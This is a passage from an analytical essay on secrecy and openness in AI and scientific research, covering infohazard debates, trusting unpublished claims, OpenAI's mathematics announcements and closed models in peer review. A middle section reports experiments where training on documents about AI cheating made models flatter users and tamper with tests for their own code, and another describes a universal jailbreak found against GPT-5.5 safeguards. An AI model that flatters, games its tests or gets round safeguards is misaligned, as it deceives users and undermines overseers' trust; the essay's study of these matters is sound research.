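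Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, argued in 2021 that the concept mostly describes conflicts of interest. She went through the 33 types of hazard in Bostrom's paper. Twelve were plainly about adversaries, and nine more involved opponents or differing interests to some degree. The other twelve mostly depended on people not reasoning as ideal decision-makers would. She supported this with a standard result from decision theory. If u(a) is how well an action a turns out and m is a fact that someone could learn, then:

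max E[u(a)] ≤ E[ max E[u(a) | m] ]

The left side is the best result people can expect if they choose an action without knowing m, and the right side is what they can expect if they learn m first. Learning m can't make them worse off on average, because they can ignore it. Taylor concluded that people should be suspicious of anyone who withholds information from them for their own good.

She did find an awkward case among people with the same goal. Two friends who can't contact each other both go to the only café they know, and meet. If each then sees an advertisement for a second café that is just as good, and picks one of the two cafés at random, they meet only half the time.

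A reply to Taylor said that "secret" was already a good word for information that helps one person at another's expense, and that the unusual case was knowledge that harms a whole group if everyone in it has it. Dangerous AI research may be like this. A company could gain from learning a training method and still be worse off once all its competitors had learned it too. Taylor's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only what one person gains by knowing something, not the effect on everyone else. But her point about conflict fits Kosoy's proposal, which was openly a plan to keep information from other researchers.

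Much of the ridicule of the label outside the safety community goes back to an incident in 2010. A LessWrong user called Roko suggested that a future AI, though otherwise benevolent, might torture simulated copies of people who had known it could exist and had not helped to build it. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the subject for several years, saying that the post had upset some readers. The ban made the idea famous as "Roko's basilisk". The term "infohazard" became associated both with ideas like this one, which supposedly harm whoever learns them, and with withholding training methods, which has little to do with such ideas.

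### Claims that nobody can check

Beren Millidge (2023), in *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes*, drew on his time at Conjecture. His main complaint was that people who call an idea hazardous stop getting critical feedback on it, and so misjudge how good it is. Critics can't show that the idea doesn't work without discussing it, but the label means they aren't supposed to discuss it. He argued that the label also brings prestige, because it implies that its user has had a powerful idea and is responsible enough to keep quiet about it.

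In a discussion of *the problem with infohazards as a concept*, a defender replied that most people who worry about infohazards see themselves as normal researchers who might stumble on something important, not as great men. A short idea that is hard to find but easy to use could let others make rapid progress through routine work. The critic and the defender could both be right about the people they had met. But prestige can distort judgement even when nobody is vain, since a researcher who never hears objections has little reason to doubt an idea.

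Someone else suggested calling such ideas "trade secrets", because people who find "exfohazard" pretentious would accept that an engineering project has things to hide. The change would make the claim sound more modest, but critics still could not test it.

Millidge proposed that researchers call an idea hazardous only if they have strong evidence that it passes four tests:

1. It advances capabilities by more than a typical NeurIPS paper.
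2. It works on real machine learning systems at scale.
3. People in machine learning don't already know it.
4. It has no implications for safety and is purely about capabilities.

These tests would have prevented many exaggerated claims, but they are very strict. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the most disputed example of safety research that helped capabilities, would have failed the fourth test because its inventors meant it to make AI controllable. In 2017 it would probably have failed the second too, since nobody had yet used it on a large language model. By the time an idea passes all four, so many people may know about it that it is hard to keep secret.

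A researcher who studies the brain for clues about AI objected to the second test in particular. He compared current AI to aeroplanes and a future kind of AI to rockets. The first rocket parts would do nothing impressive on their own and would not improve any aeroplane, but they would still be important steps towards a rocket. He also thought the danger depended on the speaker, because people ignore a stranger who announces the next big idea in AI, but many would listen to a famous scientist's conference lecture on it. He saw a case for keeping quiet about an idea and working on something else if other researchers were likely to publish it eventually, even if it had some value for safety.

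He is right that Millidge's tests would miss an important early insight. But if researchers need no evidence that an idea works, they can treat every untested hunch as dangerous, and most hunches are wrong. Conjecture's requirement to consult trusted outsiders before publishing addresses part of the problem, because those people can criticise an idea without spreading it. It would work better if at least one of them were sceptical of the whole approach. The advisers Conjecture had in mind, including Yudkowsky, Christiano and Hubinger, disagreed about much but were all prominent in the safety community.

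### Newcomers and ordinary conversation

Secrecy makes it harder to join the field. One critic complained that strict rules confine new knowledge to a small group of people who already have high standing, while anyone can read the latest work on making AI more powerful. If so, the rules slow safety research more than they slow work on more powerful AI. A defender replied that the aim is for safety researchers to succeed before others build something dangerous, and that openness is of little use if it speeds up both groups equally. Whether to publish depends on who would read the work. It makes little sense to hide a method that mostly safety researchers would notice, because they are the people who need it.

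Taylor recalled that MIRI researchers were told not even to ask one another what they were working on, in case someone had to reveal that a secret project existed. One person replied that this seemed reasonable if the information needed protecting, since some employees of intelligence agencies may not even admit where they work. Another accepted that colleagues may have to keep some secrets from one another, but thought it odd that this rule concealed so little. MIRI had admitted that it would get less criticism from outside, and a rule like this could also reduce criticism from inside.

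A member of the team that runs LessWrong advised a friend looking for a job in AI safety not to accept secrets lightly. He warned that people who know one important secret may find keeping it so tiring that they stop taking part in public discussion, and that they can no longer explain why they believe what they do. He thought public discussion stops being worth the effort for almost everyone who accepts such secrets, but he did not conclude that nobody should work at MIRI.

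The same problem affects people who choose between causes. Critics of biosecurity research in the effective altruism movement, which tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, complained in an essay that newcomers can't compare the risk from engineered diseases with the risk from AI unless they discuss how a disease might kill everyone. Senior people discourage that discussion, so newcomers have to defer to them. The case for secrecy is stronger in biology than in most AI research, because a detailed plan for an attack is more directly dangerous than a remark about how networks learn. Even so, a movement that asks people to choose their careers by comparing risks has to give them enough information to make the comparison.

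### Writing about misaligned AI as training data

A newer worry is about what AI systems could learn from writing about AI. Language models learn from internet text, which includes thousands of articles and stories about AI that deceives people and seizes power. A model might learn from them that this is how an AI behaves. It might also pick up practical knowledge, such as how researchers try to catch a deceptive model. The forum post *Is Open Alignment Research Creating an Infohazard?* describes published safety research as an "adversarial manual" that could help AI systems avoid detection.

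Some experimental evidence supports the first possibility. In January 2025 researchers at Anthropic described models they had trained on invented documents claiming that Claude often cheats to earn rewards. The documents discussed cheating but did not demonstrate it. The models became somewhat more likely to flatter users and occasionally tried to tamper with the tests for their own code. Further training typical for chatbots removed the worst of this behaviour.

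A year later, Cameron Tice and colleagues reported on models with 6.9 billion weights that they had trained from scratch on varying amounts of text about how AI behaves. Adding documents about misaligned AI made the models more likely to choose harmful actions. Adding documents about well-behaved AI had a larger effect, cutting the rate of misaligned answers from 45% to 9%. Later training shrank these differences but did not remove them.

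Both experiments used artificial documents in larger amounts than a model would normally be trained on, so they don't show how much harm an ordinary blog post or research paper does. Tice and colleagues' models were also far smaller than the leading ones, and answering questions about an imagined situation is different from acting in a real one. The experiments are better evidence that training text can influence a model's behaviour than that safety researchers' writing has already made AI worse.

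Developers can keep this writing from models without hiding it from people by filtering it out of their training data, much as O'Brien and colleagues did with dangerous biology. Authors can include an agreed string of characters that marks a document for removal. Filtering is imperfect because other websites quote and summarise marked documents without the string, each developer has to choose to respect it, and a model that can search the web may find the documents anyway. A model with no knowledge of misalignment would also be poor at helping people study it. Tice and colleagues' results suggest that developers could gain more by adding accounts of AI behaving well to the training data.

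One commenter defended the people who had written about misaligned AI for years, arguing that their writing did no harm if it can't make models misbehave. If it can, developers needed to know so that they could filter their data, and they could hardly have found out if nobody had been willing to discuss misaligned AI. This is a good defence of raising the subject, but it doesn't show that every further story or detailed account of how to evade monitoring is worth putting where models will read it.

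## How far unpublished claims can be trusted

When a group announces a result but keeps the evidence private, other people can't test the result. They can only judge how likely the group would be to announce it if it were false. MIRI's donors were in this position after 2018, and so is anyone who reads a company's account of a model that outsiders aren't allowed to examine.

### What an announcement is worth

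An invented example shows how much an announcement should change people's minds. Suppose they initially give a result a 30% chance of being sound. The group would announce it 90% of the time if it were sound, and 60% of the time if it were not, because researchers make mistakes and like good news. Once people hear the announcement, they should believe the result with a probability of

(0.30 × 0.90) / (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.60) ≈ 39%

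The announcement raises their belief by only nine percentage points, since they would probably have heard it either way. Now suppose that outsiders check the evidence and let only 10% of unsound results through, while 90% of sound ones still get through. The probability becomes

(0.30 × 0.90) / (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.10) ≈ 79%

The result is the same in both cases, and so is the group's honesty. What differs is how many bad results reach the public.

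| Share of unsound results that get through | Belief that a result is sound once it gets through |
|---|---|
| 90% | 30% |
| 60% | 39% |
| 30% | 56% |
| 10% | 79% |
| 1% | 97% |

A group that rarely announces anything wrong deserves more trust, even when it keeps its evidence private. But outsiders can learn this about a group only from earlier claims that someone was able to check.

OpenAI hurt its credibility in October 2025, when Kevin Weil, one of its managers, wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed those problems as open, replied that "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution, and that GPT-5 had found existing papers he had missed. The researchers involved admitted the mistake and deleted most of their posts, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5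 math breakthrough that never happened*. Bloom could correct the claim quickly because it concerned a public list that he knew well. A similar mistake about a private test could have gone uncorrected for much longer.

### What the holder chooses to show

Accurate evidence can also mislead readers if the group that holds it publishes only the favourable part, a practice called selective disclosure.

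In the summer of 2026 OpenAI published solutions to ten problems in mathematics and computer science that had seen no progress on the main result for at least ten years. It said that an unreleased version of Astra had found each solution for less than $2,000. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) noticed that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. If it had tried 100 problems at that price, for example, it would have failed on 90 of them and spent up to $20,000 per solution. OpenAI had disclosed more in February about its work on First Proof, a set of ten research problems meant to test whether AI can write proofs that people can check. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) includes the model's attempts at all ten, so readers could count the failures.

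Selection can't make a correct proof wrong. It distorts people's impression of how capable the model is and what its successes cost. Claims about safety are more vulnerable, because many of them concern how often a model misbehaves. Suppose an unsafe model has a 20% chance of passing any one safety test, and its developer runs five independent tests but reports only one that the model passed. The chance that there is at least one pass to report is

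1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

If a developer runs five safety tests and publishes only one good result, readers will think an unsafe model would have been very unlikely to produce it. The developer can prevent this by listing the tests in advance and reporting every result, even if it has to keep some of the test questions secret.

### Whether secrecy lets weak work survive

The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz (1989), in *The Weapon of Openness*, argued that openness gives information to a society's adversaries but benefits the society more in the long run. He defined openness as "public access to the information needed for the making of public decisions". He took his title phrase from Niels Bohr, who had agreed to support Szilard's secrecy pact in 1939 but later called openness the best weapon of a democracy. *Thoughts on the weapon of openness*, a later essay on an internet forum, infers from Kantrowitz's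 argument that an open society should end up with better technology than a secretive rival.

A secret programme has few critics, and the people who run it can use secrecy to hide waste and failure as well as discoveries. Weak work can therefore survive for years, because the only people who know about it don't want to expose it.

There are good counterexamples to the view that secrecy damages science. The Manhattan Project produced the atomic bomb in secret. The US National Security Agency probably discovered differential cryptanalysis, a method of attacking ciphers, years before academics published it. A secret programme can do sound science if it employs enough experts to check one another's work. Kantrowitz could answer that the Manhattan Project was short and driven by war, and that secrecy does its damage over decades. But the NSA and many defence contractors have worked in secret for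 decades without any obvious decline, though their record isn't decisive because larger budgets could have made up for worse research habits.

How long secrecy can be worthwhile depends on the disputed question of whether the damage it does grows over time. If the damage stays roughly constant, an organisation can keep secrets indefinitely as long as the benefits are larger, but if it grows, even justified secrecy should have an end date. Kantrowitz provides little evidence that the damage grows.

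Internal reviewers of secret work on bombs and ciphers also eventually find out whether they were right, because a bomb either explodes or doesn't, and a codebreaker can either read the message or not. An AI company gets the same kind of feedback on whether a model can write software, but much less on whether the model is safe, because a dangerous model may behave well until it has an opportunity to do harm. Internal review is therefore likely to be less reliable for AI safety than the successes of secret weapons research suggest.

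### Safety reports that readers can't fully check

Much of what the public knows about the safety of leading models comes from documents that no journal or conference has refereed. AI companies publish research on their own blogs, and they usually release a new model with a system card, which describes the tests they ran and the risks they found. Anyone can read these documents and criticise the reasoning, which is an advantage over private research. A careful blog post may also be better than a mediocre refereed paper. But readers often lack the model, the test questions or the full results, so Sasha Luccioni's objection to the GPT-4 report applies to many of these documents.

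Some omissions protect the public. A complete transcript of a model helping to plan an attack could help somebody carry one out, and OpenAI had a good reason not to release the versions of gpt-oss that it had trained to be dangerous. One compromise is to publish a risk report with the sensitive passages blacked out and let an outside reviewer read the full text. The reviewer can say whether the hidden passages support the conclusion, and whether the company removed them for safety or to avoid embarrassment. But the reviewer can't tell from the report alone whether the company ran its experiments properly or left unfavourable results out of the full version too. The reviewer needs the model and the underlying records to check this, and access agreements vary in how much they allow.

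Outside confirmation of a company's claims can be narrow, as it was with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the safeguards meant to stop people from using the model for hacking. In six hours, its experts found a universal jailbreak, a technique for getting past the safeguards in general. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, and that testing campaigns it ran with outsiders had confirmed that the final version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute couldn't properly test that final version.

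The institute could therefore confirm that the safeguards had a serious flaw, but not that OpenAI had fixed it, because its evidence came from a version that customers never received. Transformer concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. That slightly overstates the case, since outsiders took part in OpenAI's own campaigns, but OpenAI organised those campaigns and reported the outcome. Even a safeguard that blocks every attack the testers know about may fail against one they haven't found.

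### A verified proof that didn't match its paper

Mathematical claims should be easier to verify than safety claims, because a reader can check a proof without access to the model that wrote it. OpenAI tested this in the autumn of 2026, when it announced far more mathematics than anyone could quickly read.

On 8 September OpenAI said that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million-dollar prize. The problem is whether a smooth flow governed by the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down, with some quantity becoming infinite in a finite time. OpenAI said that it can, if a smooth force acts on a fluid that starts at rest. It published a paper and a version of the argument in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its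 Navier-Stokes proof* observed that anyone could run the Lean version, so nobody had to take the company's word for the mathematics.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, showed that this reassurance covers less than it seems to. A computer can confirm that the Lean proof is valid, but not that it makes the same argument as the paper. They demonstrated the difference with a school-level example. The polynomial

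p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof of this, which factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 that expression equals −1, while p(0) is 1. They asked the chatbot to write the argument in Lean. It used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof. Somebody who knew only that the Lean version had passed might conclude that the original argument was right.

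Something similar had happened in the Navier–Stokes work, though without an obvious error. One lemma in the paper limits the size of a solution and its first m derivatives by using m + 4 derivatives of the function it starts from:

‖N⁻¹F‖ (m derivatives) ≤ C × ‖F‖ (m + 4 derivatives)

The closest result in the Lean code needs m + 5, so it is weaker: it requires more information about F to reach the same conclusion. The two versions also sum different infinite series. Elsewhere, both the estimate and its proof method differ, and one estimate can't easily be converted into the other.

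Bastounis and colleagues say that the Lean code establishes the theorem, but that the paper still needs the same scrutiny as any other proof. They don't claim the paper is wrong. Anders Hansen, who led the work at Cambridge, thought the mismatch unlikely to be fatal, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). OpenAI replied that its models might have found two distinct proofs.

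Hansen's team also proved that no computer program can resolve every possible ambiguity in mathematical prose, and that this task is harder than predicting whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. Experts can still compare a particular paper with its code. The team did so in less than a month, but only because OpenAI had published both.

Outsiders have much less evidence to judge the dispute over credit. Hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had released AI-assisted work on related equations. Buckmaster accused OpenAI of taking up the problem after hearing about their research and copying their unusual approach. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026) reports that OpenAI denied having had any access to their work. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit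 controversy* (2026) describes a wider concern about whether researchers can safely use a company's AI tools on unpublished discoveries. A formal proof can't settle that, and OpenAI holds most of the records that could.

### 722 manuscripts and the mathematicians' protests

Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, wrote in a joint letter published on 11 September that the aims of AI companies and mathematicians were "severely misaligned", because solving a problem is only a means of gaining understanding. By that standard, a correct proof that is hard to understand is a small achievement.

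OpenAI responded later that month by announcing an advisory group of nine mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. WAM's *OpenAI forms independent math and AI advisory group* (2026) quotes the company as saying it would give mathematicians "a voice in how we move forward". OpenAI doesn't pay the members, and they may publish their advice, but they don't advise on the pace of the company's internal progress. Martin Hairer, a member who had also signed the protest letter, warns in Infobae's *OpenAI se apoya en un grupo de matemáticos de élite* (2026) that it would be very naive to expect AI companies not to adapt whatever the group says for their own publicity.

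On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, covering 372 groups of results, most of them from an unreleased model. It had formalized about 300 of the main results in the proof assistant Lean. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, wrote in Information Age (2026) that OpenAI soon withdrew three papers because of an elementary error and corrected several others whose mistakes had invalidated their results. A senior colleague told her that one paper was so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have rejected it immediately. Lee took the withdrawals as a sign that OpenAI had not checked enough before publishing.

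The withdrawals are also evidence that publication works. Outsiders could read the manuscripts, and OpenAI kept a public record of its changes. But the company left most of the checking to people who hadn't asked for it, and withheld information that would have helped them judge the model. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* reports that OpenAI disclosed neither the model's name nor the prompts, although its own advisory group had recommended disclosing both. Without the prompts, readers can't tell how much help the model received, and without a list of failed attempts, they can't tell how often it succeeds.

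The Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, called the release a demonstration of power instead of scholarship. "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done," it said in a statement reported by The Indian Express. It noted that the advisory group had first recommended that AI companies not try advanced mathematical problems on their internal models at all. The group feared a two-tier system in which the companies outrun everyone else. OpenAI said it had released the results to enable further progress and had drawn on the group's advice about how to release them.

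Some mathematicians think the episode will make their field more secretive. Bryna Kra of Northwestern University worries that colleagues will stop sharing ideas, and Buckmaster said some young researchers fear they have helped OpenAI by using its tools. Terence Tao, one of the Fields medallists who signed the letter, observed that the new results were leading to far fewer seminars and collaborations than breakthroughs usually do. If Kra is right, a company that announces work from private models can make even people who never agreed to keep a secret less open.

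### The proof that five physicists withheld

OpenAI handled its next large result differently. On 26 October it announced that an unreleased model had proved the existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Physicists already trust the theory because its predictions are extremely accurate, but nobody had shown that it rests on firm mathematical foundations. This is the first half of another of the million-dollar problems. The second half, which the proof doesn't address, is to show that the theory has a "mass gap", meaning its lightest particle has a mass above zero.

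The model had written the 1,147-page proof by 9 September. In an announcement quoted in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (Woit, 2026), OpenAI said that it had waited for the Lean version because the work was so long and complex. That version was finished on 16 October. Ten days later, OpenAI gave both versions to a committee of five physicists, chaired by the Nobel laureate David Gross, instead of publishing them, and let the committee decide when to release them.

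The committee said it wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before releasing it, and later said it was also checking whether earlier researchers had received fair credit. Neither the committee nor OpenAI gave safety as a reason, so the case is not an example of researchers withholding an information hazard. But it does show what a small group of reviewers with exclusive access can establish, which is useful for judging partly hidden safety reports.

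On 10 November the committee said it was satisfied and released about a million lines of Lean code. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the committee had checked that the theorem in the code matched the problem, but said "we do not claim to fully understand" the written proof. It did not publish the written proof until 25 November, when it released everything it still held.

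*Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), that day's statement, reports that the theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was at first slightly too weak to show that the theory in question was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. The committee also found that the proof didn't properly credit the earlier work it depended on. The physicists wrote that for a problem like this, a computer can settle whether a formal proof is valid, and the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". Reviewers of safety reports face a similar question when a company has run its tests correctly but the tests measure something less than the danger it claims to have ruled out.

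Peter Woit, who teaches mathematics at Columbia University, still thought the announcement was misleading. He argued in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that, under the official description of the prize problem, this kind of existence proof does not count unless its author also proves further properties of the theory, such as a mass gap. But Edward Witten, who helped write that description and is a member of OpenAI's mathematics advisory group, called the proof a "very important milestone". They may not disagree about the mathematics, since a proof can be important and still fall short of solving half the prize problem.

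Woit had a stronger case against another part of the announcement. OpenAI had claimed a "unified completion" of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles and forces. Woit could not see the work until the committee released it a month later. He immediately raised a basic objection in *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, writing that the model's construction had nothing to do with the Standard Model because it lacked the Higgs field, which gives particles their mass. The committee had not finished assessing that part, and it labelled all the newly released material as unassessed.

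Douglas and colleagues defended a short, fixed delay so that material can appear with an explanation of what it proves. They compared it to the few days that arXiv's moderators hold new papers. A commenter on Woit's blog replied that arXiv doesn't advertise a paper's title and summary while withholding the paper. The objection is a good one, because the public had already heard the claim and the delay withheld only the evidence they needed to test it. For those weeks, people had to rely on the announcement and then on the committee's verdict.

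The advisory group of mathematicians had called for immediate release, and the committee eventually accepted that a group shouldn't set the rules for a delay that it also enforces. The committee wanted physicists to decide on a policy together, preferably through a professional society, and promised not to delay any more material until they had done so. Withholding the written proof had become less effective after 10 November, because within hours of the code's release other groups were using AI to reconstruct and publish explanations of the proof.

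OpenAI could have avoided much of the dispute by waiting for the committee to finish before announcing anything. It had already kept the proof private for almost seven weeks without asking the public to believe a claim that nobody could check. Waiting longer would have had a drawback, because others were working on the same problem, including Alpöge, who was posting his attempts publicly.

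## Closed models in peer review and academic experiments

The five physicists who checked OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof had the complete work and spent weeks on it. Reviewers at a machine learning conference are volunteers with a deadline, and many of the papers they receive describe experiments on models that neither they nor the authors can inspect. Using such a model can spoil an experiment even if the company has no secret to protect, because the company may change or withdraw the model at any time.

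### What a reviewer needs

To judge an experiment, a reviewer needs a clear account of the method and data, preferably with the code. The system being tested also has to stay the same long enough for somebody else to test it again. *ACL'23 Peer Review Policies*, by Rogers, Boyd-Graber and Okazaki, suggested that reviewers at the 2023 ACL conference on language technology imagine explaining by email how to reproduce a paper's results to somebody with a strong background in computer science or linguistics. They could then judge whether the paper contained enough detail by how much the email would have to add. Authors also had to say whether they had reported the number of parameters in the models they used. Those who used GPT-4 could not report it, because OpenAI had kept it secret.

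*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) analyses what goes wrong when researchers experiment on closed models. One problem is that the models change. Between March and June 2023, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4's performance at recognising prime numbers shifted by up to 60%. Nobody can repeat the GPT-3.5 tests, because OpenAI has retired both the March and June versions.

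Another problem is that a chatbot contains more than a language model. The company may add hidden instructions, filters, web search or a calculator, and may change any of them without notice. If the chatbot is good at arithmetic, outsiders can't tell whether the model or a calculator is producing the answers.

Closed models also reveal too little. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model has some grasp of the physical world. Michaelov and colleagues use the example of a camper who has forgotten her pillow and fills an old sweater with something else. Leaves would be an unusual choice, but water would be impossible, so the researcher checks whether

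p(leaves | story) > p(water | story)

where p is the probability that the model gives to each word as the next one. Anyone with the weights can calculate both numbers. A closed model usually returns only the text it generates, and asking it which word is more likely tests its ability to answer questions about language, which is a different skill.

Whether these problems matter depends on what the researcher wants to show.

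| Aim of the experiment | Is a closed model enough? | Are open weights enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Show that some system can do a task | Yes | Yes |
| Produce a solution that people can check, such as a proof | Yes | Yes |
| Measure how a model performs | Only if the version stays fixed | Yes |
| Compare models | Only if, in addition, outsiders can separate the model from the software around it | Yes |
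| Explain a model's behaviour from its answers | Only if, in addition, the company reveals more than the text | Yes |
| Explain a model from its internal parts | No | Sometimes, but the training data or code may be necessary |

Companies could meet some of these conditions by letting researchers choose an exact model version and promising to keep it available. Michaelov and colleagues knew of no company that did so with adequate assurances. *The Use of Open Models in Research*, by Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, identifies more than 250 publications that used open models in ways that required access to the weights, so the last rows of the table describe a substantial body of work.

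### The end of Codex

In March 2023, OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would stop supporting Codex, a code-writing model it had released in 2021. (OpenAI has since reused the name for other products.) AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models* warned that hundreds of academic papers would no longer be reproducible. The newsletter had found 96 papers on arXiv that mentioned Codex in their abstracts. That count may include papers that only discussed the model and miss others that used it without naming it in the abstract, but it supports "about a hundred" better than "hundreds".

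OpenAI recommended GPT-3.5 as a replacement for Codex. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* described it as probably better at programming, while AI Snake Oil said it was worse in some settings. Which model performs better matters a great deal to developers, but even a better model can't stand in for the original when a scientist is trying to repeat an experiment. If the new model gives a different result, the original paper may have been wrong, or the two models may simply differ.

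After researchers complained, OpenAI said they could apply to keep using Codex "for a limited period of time". This let some work continue, but because OpenAI decided who qualified, it still controlled who could check published results. At the time, OpenAI also kept fixed versions of its newer models for only three months, so a model could become unavailable while a paper about it was still under review.

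### Why closed models make bad baselines

By the spring of 2023, many language researchers felt they had to include ChatGPT or GPT-4 as a baseline, an existing system that researchers compare with their own. In *Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines*, Rogers (2023) proposed that reviewers should not require authors to compare their work with any model that is not "open and reasonably reproducible".

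She used "open" to mean that anyone can download the model, run it offline and share it, and that its makers document the training data for each version. "Reasonably reproducible" means that anyone with enough computing power could rebuild it from the published information. BLOOM, a large model built by an international group of researchers, qualifies even though rebuilding it would take a supercomputer.

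Rogers argued that a comparison with a closed model can't show that a new method is better, which is what machine learning papers usually claim. The closed model might already use the same method. It might also have more parameters or better data, in which case its score is weak evidence about the method. And its training data might have included the test questions, a fault called contamination.

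A little algebra shows how much contamination can matter. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to a share s of the test and gets a share a of the remaining questions right. Its score is

score = s + (1 − s) × a

If a model has memorised a quarter of a test's answers and gets 60% of the rest right, it scores 70%. A model that has memorised none and scores 65% is better at the task but ranks lower. Readers can correct for this if they know what share of the answers was memorised, but outsiders can't know that for a closed model with secret training data.

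Building new tests is slow and expensive, and contamination further discourages people from doing it. If one careless user submits a test to a chatbot whose owner trains on conversations, that company's later models may do well on the test because they were trained on it. Rogers noticed that OpenAI treated contamination inconsistently. It left one set of tests, BIG-bench, out of its GPT-4 report because of contamination, but included results for a graduate admissions writing exam that was entirely contaminated.

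People may learn little even from a discovery about a closed model. ChatGPT could play chess, badly, but this is less remarkable than it seems because its training text contained a lot of chess. If researchers publish a list of failures, the company can correct those answers and leave the underlying fault in place. Rogers still wanted independent studies of commercial systems. She suggested studying how people use them and what harm results, because a company can't refute such findings by changing a few answers.

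Part of her proposal has become policy. ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing system for ACL's conferences, now tells reviewers that asking for a comparison with a closed model is reasonable only if it "directly bears on the claim the authors are making". Authors can report reviewers who ignore this. Michaelov and colleagues knew of no other venue with a policy on studying closed models. ACL (2024) also encouraged, but did not require, authors who needed a language model for their research to choose an open one.

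The rule protects authors from an unreasonable demand, but they can still base a whole paper on a closed model. Michaelov and colleagues would go further and let reviewers reject papers that fail to justify conclusions drawn from one. It is also unclear how many authors needed protection. Rogers expected reviewers to ask "but where's GPT-4?" but gave no count of papers rejected for leaving it out.

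### Test questions sent to ChatGPT

The best figures on contamination through use come from *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2024). The researchers collected 255 papers from about the first ten months after ChatGPT's release, of which 212 had evaluated GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. OpenAI's terms allowed it to train on conversations from the ChatGPT website, but not on material sent through its paid API from March 2023 onwards. The researchers therefore counted the test questions that people had entered on the website.

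Ninety of the 212 papers (42%) had used the website. Together they exposed about 4.7 million examples from 263 datasets, and they exposed more than half of those datasets almost completely. Some authors included the correct answers. Most of the exposure happened before the API became available, but some continued until September 2023, partly because the website was free.

These figures show what OpenAI was allowed to train on, not what it did train on. Users could opt out, though Balloccu and colleagues found no sign that any of the researchers had. They also assumed that researchers had submitted a whole dataset unless the paper said otherwise, which may have inflated the total. An earlier study found that ChatGPT improved on a test after researchers had tried it on the same questions. That is consistent with contamination, but general improvements to the model could also explain it.

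Balloccu and colleagues also recorded how carefully the authors had worked. Seventy of the papers had passed peer review, so the figures roughly indicate whether reviewers were catching the problems.

| Practice | Peer-reviewed papers (70) | Preprints (142) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared both the prompts and a code or data repository | 34 (49%) | 72 (51%) |
| Reported the version of the model | 29 (41%) | 33 (23%) |
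| Made no comparison with an open model or another method | 30 (43%) | 71 (50%) |
| Tested the models being compared on different samples | 34 (49%) | 54 (38%) |

The peer-reviewed papers were more likely to name the version, but they made unequal comparisons more often. Typically, the authors tested ChatGPT on a small random sample and the other systems on the complete test, and some used only 10 to 50 questions for ChatGPT. For a model that is right about half the time, the usual margin of error with n questions is

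1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / n)

The 95% margin of error for a score of 50% is about 31 percentage points on 10 questions and 3 points on 1,000. A ten-point difference on ten questions is therefore almost no evidence of a real difference.

The comparison between the two groups suggests that in 2023 a weak experiment on a closed model was not a major obstacle to publication. The comparison is crude, because some of the preprints were still under review and nobody knows what the rejected papers looked like, but it is the closest thing here to evidence on acceptance.

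### Whether academics can ignore the strongest systems

One objection to Rogers is that academics who avoid the best models will make themselves irrelevant. Students were already asking how to stay relevant when industry had so much more computing power. A method that improves a weak open model may be useless on a stronger one, and a failure that researchers spend a year studying may no longer occur in the products people use.

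Rogers answered that popularity is a poor measure of relevance, and that GPT-4 shows only what some unknown combination of methods and data can achieve. Michaelov and colleagues similarly argue that nobody should choose a closed model just because of its reported scores, since those scores are unreliable. That rule is too strict if it means disregarding large differences between models. A researcher doesn't need a precise comparison to know that the best systems of 2026 can do things that small academic models can't.

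Michaelov and colleagues do accept closed models as evidence that a task is possible, and as a rough upper limit to compare with the results of open models. They also think that anyone studying how AI affects people should generally test the systems people use. A study of whether chatbots mislead their users would be less informative if it tested a model that nobody uses.

Safety research is harder to fit into this scheme because some dangerous behaviour may appear only in the most capable models, so a study of weaker open ones could miss it. Explaining that behaviour may also require the weights, which outsiders can't get. Academics can often study a similar ability in an open model some months later, but that delay could be too long for a danger that appears first in a closed model. Outsiders would then need the company to give them access.

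The dispute is also about how much openness is enough. Many leading open-weight models would fail Rogers's standard because their makers don't document the training data. Michaelov and colleagues accept open weights for most comparisons, although they acknowledge that unknown training data can still distort a result. Their standard is easier to apply because fewer models meet Rogers's, and those that do are usually weaker.

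### The same quarrel in medicine

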